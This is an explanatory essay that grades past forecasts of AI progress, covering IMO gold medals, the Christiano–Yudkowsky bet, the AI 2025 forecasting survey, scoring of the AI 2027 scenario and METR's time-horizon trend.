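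Most of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so this is not a result about AI in particular. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. MATH scores, by contrast, rose quickly.

The two rules can be reconstructed for MATH in hindsight. When the tournament closed at the end of October 2022, the record score was 50.3%. The no-change rule would have missed the end-of-2024 score of 94.8% by 44.5 points. A straight line through the March 2021 and June 2022 scores passes 100% around the end of 2023, so a forecaster would have had to cap the forecast at 100%, which would have missed by 5.2 points. An S-curve through the same two scores gives 99%. The experts' median forecast of 80% missed by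 about 15 points.

Both curves look accurate here because the score was near its ceiling, where any steep line ends up roughly right. For June 2023, when the score was further from its ceiling, the straight line was 13 to 16 points too high, depending on how one counts the months, and the S-curve was 18 points too high.

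## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025

In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the minimum for a gold medal. Four years before the contest, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would win gold was 2043.

### The contest, the silver and the gold

The IMO is the most prestigious mathematics contest for high school students. Contestants sit two 4.5-hour exams of three problems each. Graders give each solution up to 7 points, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the threshold depends on how hard humans find the problems. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years,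 and five were needed in the other seven.

In July 2024, DeepMind announced that two specialised systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system worked under contest conditions. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and *AI achieves silver medal standard* reports that the systems took up to three days on some of them.

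The 2025 models wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit, without tools or internet access. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and that three former medallists had graded it. Google announced its result two days later, and the IMO's coordinators had graded it. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6.

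The mathematician Terence Tao warned that scores like these depend heavily on the conditions, such as whether someone picks the best of many attempts. The conditions matter a great deal for comparing AI with students, but less for scoring the forecasts, most of which were about whether an AI would reach a gold-level score within the time limit.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, were arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth or jumpy, and they looked for a concrete question they disagreed on. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025 under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such a system.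 Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no number.

Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and he objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be open-source. Christiano spelled out his own terms in 2025 in a comment on Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would not count partial credit, a system that anyone had adjusted after seeing the problems, or the best of a hundred separate attempts. He thought he would have given a 10% chance if the AI could have tried the 2025 problems at any time until December.

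He first thought gold was significantly more than five years away, but he arrived at 8% after looking at old exams and finding that the thresholds were lower and the problems more mechanical than he remembered. He thought a traditional theorem prover might manage the geometry, some inequalities and equations, and the easiest problem of each day, and that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He considered a language model very unlikely to be able to solve hard combinatorics problems.

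One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought his estimate was still too low. The commenter argued that software could probably already solve nearly any olympiad geometry problem, which was worth 14 points in a year with two of them. Solving the easiest combinatorics problem and one more in algebra or number theory would then put gold within reach. This reasoning fit 2024 well, when AlphaGeometry 2 quickly solved the geometry problem, but the systems that won gold a year later were general language models.

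### What the crowds forecast

The Metaculus medians below are as quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The ratios compare them with July 2025.

| Forecast made | Median date | Miss | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 18 years late | 5.5 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 4 years late | 2.3 |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 3 years late | 2.5 |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 year late | 2.0 |

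These ratios probably overstate the crowd's error. The question, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), counts only open-source AI, and it stayed open after the July 2025 results with a median of 15 August 2026. Forecasters who considered the open-source condition had reason to predict a later date than for AI in general, though it is unclear how many did.

The other forecasts are probabilities of gold by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute supplies the two from its 2022 tournament.

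| Forecaster | Made | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold | early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Manifold | 25 July 2024, after the silver | 69% | 0.10 |
| Manifold | early 2025 | 85% | 0.02 |
| Manifold | 2025, before the gold | 45% | 0.30 |

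These scores all come from one event, so they can't show whether 16% was a better-reasoned forecast than 8%, or whether 85% was overconfident.

Real-money markets are harder to score because they were about a different event. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows the trades in a Polymarket contract with $1 million in volume that would pay out only if the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a competition funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, showed that an AI had won. The last "yes" shares sold for 0.1 cents, although two companies had reached gold level. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on the same two bodies. In spring 2025 a Manifold user complained that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another replied that the real-money traders were probably betting on open-source AI. If so, much of that 40-point gap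 came from the resolution rules and is weak evidence of which crowd understood AI better.

### Where the late improvement came from

Manifold's price rose sharply as traders reacted to news of the silver medal, though the market's method did not change that week. The site shows a 20-point jump after a retracted article leaked the result and a 30-point jump after DeepMind's announcement. The two jumps may overlap, so the price before them was somewhere between 19% and 39%.

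The market's price reached 85% in early 2025, when traders were discussing OpenAI's new reasoning models, but fell to 45% at some point before the gold, only five points above its early 2022 price. A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. Its price also fell, from 69% to 52% and then to 44%, as more people joined. One trader pointed out that AlphaProof had caused the original jump. Google had published almost nothing about it since, which Epoch AI also found surprising.

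That early price is weak evidence of good forecasting, however. A trader who had just bet it down from 58% to 40% thought the bet was a bargain but complained that it would lock up his play money for years. Prices that are too high are more likely to last when traders gain so little by correcting them.

The median forecast date on Metaculus fell by 14 years between July 2021 and July 2022, well before the silver medal, and by three over the next two years. After 2022, forecasters kept expecting a wait about twice as long as the real one, so their error shrank mainly because the event was getting closer.

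After the silver, a forecaster could have roughly estimated the chance of gold from the medal thresholds alone. A system that always solves four problems would have won gold in three of the ten years before 2025, which gives 30% before allowing for any progress. The three-day solving times are a reason to lower that estimate, and the year of further work is a reason to raise it.

### The evidence from other tests

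Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was practically no trend to extrapolate. By 2025 there were two, and they pointed in opposite directions.

The favourable evidence came from easier tests. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, ranked tests by how long a top human needs for each problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the American contest AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. His colleague Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, noted that labs were still reporting GSM8K scores in 2024 and that models had since saturated MATH and then AIME. Someone who had watched models progress from GSM8K to MATH to AIME in about a year could reasonably have expected them to reach the IMO's level soon.

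But Wei published the list together with his result, so it is a reconstructed trend. It also hides a difference between the last two steps. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it and developers can reward a model automatically for being right. An olympiad proof runs to pages, and experts take hours to grade one. (Wei's own recorded forecast was much worse than his list. In 2021, as Steinhardt's doctoral student, he predicted that the MATH record would be 30% by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.)

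The unfavourable trend came from tests of proofs. Leading models scored under 5% on the 2025 US olympiad when researchers tested them in March. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released soon afterwards, scored about 25%, and in May Google reported that an unreleased version called Deep Think had solved one of the medium-hard problems. The scores were low but rising quickly, and the traders who quoted the 5% overlooked the rise.

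Greg Burnham of Epoch AI weighed both kinds of evidence just before the contest and published probabilities. He gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems. One solved five, so his Brier score was 0.16. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would find a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Both models solved problem 3, for a score of 0.90. He also gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. Google didn't release them, so this forecast can't be scored.

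Luck with the problems explains part of Burnham's miss. In the follow-up, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), he used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Problem 3 was rated 25, while the hard problem that AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Five of the six problems were rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". Burnham concluded that the gold showed better reliability but no new ability. An easy exam doesn't make gold easy, because it also raises human scores and therefore the threshold, but this one suited models that were good at routine proofs and poor at inventive ones.

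### Public and unreleased models

The last evidence to arrive was the most misleading. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, ran the publicly available models on the 2025 olympiad within days of the contest. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in at least one of four tries and got partial credit on two others. Grok 4 scored 11.9%. One day before OpenAI's announcement, people were still sharing these results as proof of AI's limits.

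The tests were accurate, but they did not cover the models that won gold. OpenAI's was an experimental system that the company did not plan to release for months. As with AlphaGo's private match against Fan Hui, outsiders were forecasting without the best evidence, which was available only inside a company.

Traders had partly allowed for gold going to an unpublished model. On Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, a market with only nine traders, the price was 12%, against about 45% for any AI. If the two prices are comparable, traders assigned about 33 of those 45 percentage points, or nearly three quarters, to unpublished models.

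Release dates explain only part of the difference. According to Brown, the experimental model spent hours on a problem, whereas earlier ones had spent seconds or minutes. MathArena had already found that a model scored much higher when it wrote 32 solutions and chose among them. A UCLA professor later reported getting the full gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro with elaborate prompting and no extra training. So a standard test can understate what even a public model can do, because a company trying to win a contest will use far more computation on each problem than a tester does.

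Asking insiders would have helped only somewhat. Brown said that people at a leading lab usually know where the frontier is months before anyone else, but that this result used very recent techniques and surprised many researchers at OpenAI too.

### Did the bet vindicate Yudkowsky?

Christiano confirmed that the AI had succeeded, and the Manifold market resolved yes. He had written in advance that Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit for this outcome, log₂(0.16/0.08), because Yudkowsky's probability was twice his. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have got log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. If the bet were a fair test of their general views, someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. One commenter thought that update was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

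A factor of two is also small compared with how far apart Yudkowsky and Christiano were. Yudkowsky argued that AI progress is jagged and keeps surprising gradualists, citing AlphaGo and GPT-3. In their 2021 dialogue, Christiano answered that AI would pass slowly through the human range on many tasks, and that Yudkowsky's bets about 2025 would mostly turn out wrong. The olympiad record partly supports each of them. Gold came much sooner than Christiano expected, yet AI took a year to go from silver to the minimum score for gold and still could not solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had been prepared to put the chance of gold at only 16%, so his view had not predicted it either.

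Christiano's second forecast held up, partly because of how he had defined the hardest problem. He chose problem 6, except in a few cases, such as when problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. That exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. AlphaProof failed on it but solved problem 6, which almost no human did. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither model solved it. His 4% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.002. It was closer than his first forecast to his actual belief that inventive combinatorics would be hard for machines.

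Christiano explained his miss on gold before the contest. He wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that he had overrated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well. He also noted that Yudkowsky had chosen this bet because it was the Christiano forecast he most disagreed with. A bet chosen that way is more likely to expose an error than a random one, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of Christiano's forecasts.

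Yudkowsky similarly stressed in 2022 that he and Christiano had settled on the olympiad only after he had named several outcomes that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. These included the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Those would have tested the disagreement more directly, but none could be settled by 2025.

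Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. In a later discussion, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, he guessed that getting from an olympiad gold to AI that transforms research would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute, or equivalent algorithmic progress, given a similar effort to collect training data. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the rate measured up to 2025, it would reach that level in 2028 or 2029.

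## Five benchmarks forecast a year ahead, 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Binksmith directs AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and Dean and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the survey opened, people in the field were arguing about whether AI progress was stalling. Five questions were about benchmark records, four about OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, one about company revenue and one about public concern.

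The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, in a newsletter and through their own networks, so the respondents were self-selected. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the AI researchers in the 2023 survey had put a similar milestone at 2047. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. The survey falls between an expert survey and a crowd forecast, because most respondents had experience in AI but the organisers ranked them on a leaderboard, as in a forecasting tournament.

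### The benchmark results

All five benchmarks bear on whether AI could do AI research, some more directly than others.

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, scaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems reported in Python software projects, which the AI must fix.
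- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest.
- OSWorld has several hundred simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of gain forecast | Miss | Miss of no-change forecast |
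|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.03 too low | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 | 7.1 points too high | 9.2 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 20 points too low | 47 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 12.6 points too low | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 | 0.7 points too low | 16.7 points |

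The median respondent beat the no-change forecast on every benchmark, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasts were much better than the Hypermind crowd's in 2021, when the gain it predicted on MATH for the first year was 13% of the actual gain.

Some of this accuracy may reflect who answered, since people who expect fast progress will seem accurate in any year of fast progress. The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified is some evidence against this. Epoch AI finds that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, so the five results are not independent.

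### How much depends on the starting value

The 71.7% in the table is the score OpenAI reported for its reasoning model o3, which it announced about three weeks into the survey. OpenAI gave o3 five tries at each problem and counted the best one. Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single tries, because a working engineer usually can't see the hidden tests that decide whether a fix is right. Under their rule, the record was 55% when the survey opened. Measured from 55%, the share of gain forecast falls from 1.77 to 1.27, which is the fairer figure. The raw miss is 7.1 points from either starting score.

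Correcting the starting value makes the Cybench forecast look worse. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45%, the share of the actual gain that respondents forecast falls from 0.57 to 0.46. The 35% figure probably also lowered their forecasts. If they had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error.

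The FrontierMath forecast overstates the crowd's accuracy more than the other four do. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. OpenAI's reported score for o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the eventual result and the later median about 10 points above it, or roughly 10% and 50%. The pooled median was 40% because of how many people happened to answer in each period. If the survey had closed a month earlier, its published forecast would have been about a quarter of the actual result.

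The 24% and the 40.7% outcome also come from different tests, the first run by OpenAI itself and the second by Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's tests, o3's best score was about 18.7%.

RE-Bench and OSWorld also have measurement problems. The RE-Bench outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the 24.5% and 72.6% scores come from partly different tests. Epoch AI first put the OSWorld outcome at 66.3% and corrected it after publishing its review. The earlier figure would have made the share of gain 0.85.

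### The reasons respondents gave

A few dozen people explained their forecasts in writing. Epoch AI found two common mistakes in the Cybench explanations. Many respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier benchmarks and wrote only that the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies to hold back good results, because a high score on a hacking test would suggest that a model was dangerous and invite scrutiny. But Anthropic itself published the top score, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had reimplemented.

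The respondents who forecast SWE-bench Verified gave better arguments but still guessed too high. They wrote that coding suited reasoning models and that labs trained specifically for this benchmark, which Anthropic often put first in its announcements. They also wrote that the top score should end the year near the ceiling, because scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve.

Epoch AI agreed with all of these arguments and found the result slightly puzzling. It estimates that only 5–10% of the problems are flawed, which is too few to explain why scores stopped at 81%. But all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. To reach the median forecast of 88%, one model with a single try at each problem would have had to solve more than all of those models combined. So the ceiling that respondents had in mind was probably right for the benchmark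 but too high for any one system.

On OSWorld, the cautious respondents thought that AI would struggle to read a screen, but it turned out that a model can do many of the tasks by typing commands instead. On RE-Bench, a few forecasts were impossible because they exceeded 1.82, the average of the organisers' estimates of the best achievable result on each task.

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, came third overall. She registered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement. She later wrote that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, though she usually underestimates benchmark scores.

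### Confidence and timelines

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and a bit over a third of those who answered a benchmark question did. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome. This is a good result, given that the Metaculus crowd had been overconfident on numeric AI questions before 2021. The share varied by benchmark, with 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on Cybench. The people who gave intervals may also have been more careful than the rest.

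The survey is less informative about long-range forecasts. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Lifland (2026) notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" put AI on course for 2030. The qualifier is justified because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as accurately, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't favour either date. Much of the disagreement about dates is over what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades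 because he thinks the scores are a poor guide to how close it is.

### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than the total for the past year. The forecast gain was 44% of the actual gain, and only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome.

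Part of the error again came from the starting value. The organisers gave $4.7 billion as the latest total, but its largest part was OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year.

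Misreading the question explains less. Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion was close to the companies' total revenue for 2025, so she at first thought she had answered the wrong question. She then concluded that she must have multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth rate, which gives an annualised forecast whatever it is called. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI read, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the yearly total.

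A trend line would have done better than the crowd. The organisers' notes listed OpenAI's annualised revenue at $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's at $100 million in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. Extending each company's growth at a constant rate to December 2025 gives $18.4 billion for OpenAI and $6.3 billion for Anthropic, or about $25 billion together. That misses by under $6 billion, while the crowd missed by $14 billion. However, this forecast was reconstructed afterwards, and a forecaster at the time had a reason to doubt it. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and extending that growth rate would have given less than $6 billion.

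The crowd erred in the opposite direction on public concern, which it overestimated. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The no-change forecast missed by about 0.2 points and the crowd by 1.4. Epoch AI suspects that most forecasters didn't think hard about this question and chose a small round number.

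The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings had yes-or-no answers. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Risk area | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
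| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but it depends on one question whose resolution is doubtful. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the chemical and biological question ambiguous. The final review counted it as a yes. Without that question, the average is 0.14. Forecasters had mostly argued that models would not invent new kinds of threat, which still seems right, but the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training.

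### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then improves itself to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, all during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario's forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity they estimated a pace, which is 1 if reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For a quantity that grows steadily, this is roughly the inverse of the share of gain forecast. They concluded that quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the forecast pace, equivalent to a share of about 1.5.

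The scenario overshot most clearly on SWE-bench Verified. It had the record rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, and the end-of-year record was still four points short of 85%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. This forecast was closer than the survey's, but Lifland and Kokotajlo were predicting only eight months ahead and had more recent revenue figures. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had completed a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's. They also graded their forecast of coding time horizons, but the result depends on which of two versions of the forecast curve is used.

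The lowest grade, 17%, went to AI research uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's own software research. Kokotajlo explained on the AI blog Second Thoughts that uplift had grown about as fast as the scenario predicted, but from a lower starting level. After his team wrote the scenario, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. His team then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The scenario's starting level was wrong, but the grade isn't evidence that uplift grew at a sixth of the forecast speed. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the forecast and the outcome are estimates by the same people.

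The 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because seven of the 15 concern compute and those were mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because they consider compute less informative than direct measures of ability. This is reasonable, but it gives a single uncertain estimate such as uplift as much weight as seven compute figures. If there were five equal categories with a mean of 65%, leaving out uplift would raise the mean to 77%.

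The choice of average matters because Lifland and Kokotajlo used the pace to calculate a date. The scenario starts in April 2025 and places a stage 1.75 years later, in January 2027. At 65% of the pace, that stage would arrive 1.75/0.65 = 2.7 years after the start. The table shows the same calculation for the other averages.

| Method | Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
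| The scenario itself | 100% | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| Categories, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | late 2028 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | mid-2028 |

The same 15 results are therefore consistent with start dates for the process that differ by almost a year and end dates that differ by a year and a half. These dates don't account for slower growth in compute, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought would push the period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

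They graded their qualitative predictions more favorably, judging most to be on pace. Some were easy, and they concede that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. One clear miss was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and they now estimate at zero to two.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the change reflects faster progress in 2026. Revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast, and by spring Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). But the August grade also used a different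 list of predictions, which dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute forecasts, and split uplift into two estimates. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

The team's biggest error was now its forecast of public concern. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the team should trust the poll over their own impression. One team member agreed that, with no other information, people should trust the poll. The team also considered leaving the category out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI advances. That is a fair point about timelines, but removing a category after forecasting it badly would raise the team's grade.

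### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion and run to the end of December, so none of the year-end answers are final. Cotra published her own forecasts for several of the same quantities. Interim figures exist for some of these quantities, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale.

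| Quantity | Late 2025 | Cotra's median for December 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 161 in August |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | about $60 billion in spring, without xAI |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | no rise by August |

In August the index was growing by about 15 points a year. At that rate it would end the year near 167, two points below her forecast. She had given a 20% chance that the three companies' revenue would be below $60 billion in December, but two of them had reached that level by spring, after revenue roughly doubled in under six months. Revenue needed to grow only another 1.8-fold by December to match her median, so she may have underestimated it for a second year.

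## METR's time horizon, 2025 to 2026: extending a doubling trend

The coding curve in *AI 2027* uses the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Time horizons have no maximum and put AIs from different years on one scale, as Elo ratings did for chess programs. The horizons lay close to a straight line when plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster could extend the line. Forecasts for the end of 2026 can soon be checked.

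### From human timings to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. It runs each AI six times on every task, and reviewers check whether the AI passed any by exploiting the scorer.

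For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A modelling note from METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's first figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

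The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. When an AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. Its success rate also varies among tasks at the horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A shrinking doubling time

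In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024. Only six data points supported the faster estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's next version of the chart.

Evidence for a faster rate grew during 2025. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by that month, more than three times GPT-5's.

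In January 2026 METR removed flawed tasks from its suite and added longer ones, and the new estimate of the doubling time was about four months. The commentary put the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic rewards) took up a sizable share of developers' compute.

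That slowdown had not come by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

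The earlier figures in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| AI | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
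| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

GPT-5's time horizon is three hours here instead of 2 hours 17 minutes, probably because METR changed its tasks in January and corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. A forecast can therefore miss partly because METR has revised the value the forecast started from.

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, growing 120-fold in about four years. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 4.7 months, growing 180-fold in under three years. These doubling times are rough because each is calculated from only two models.

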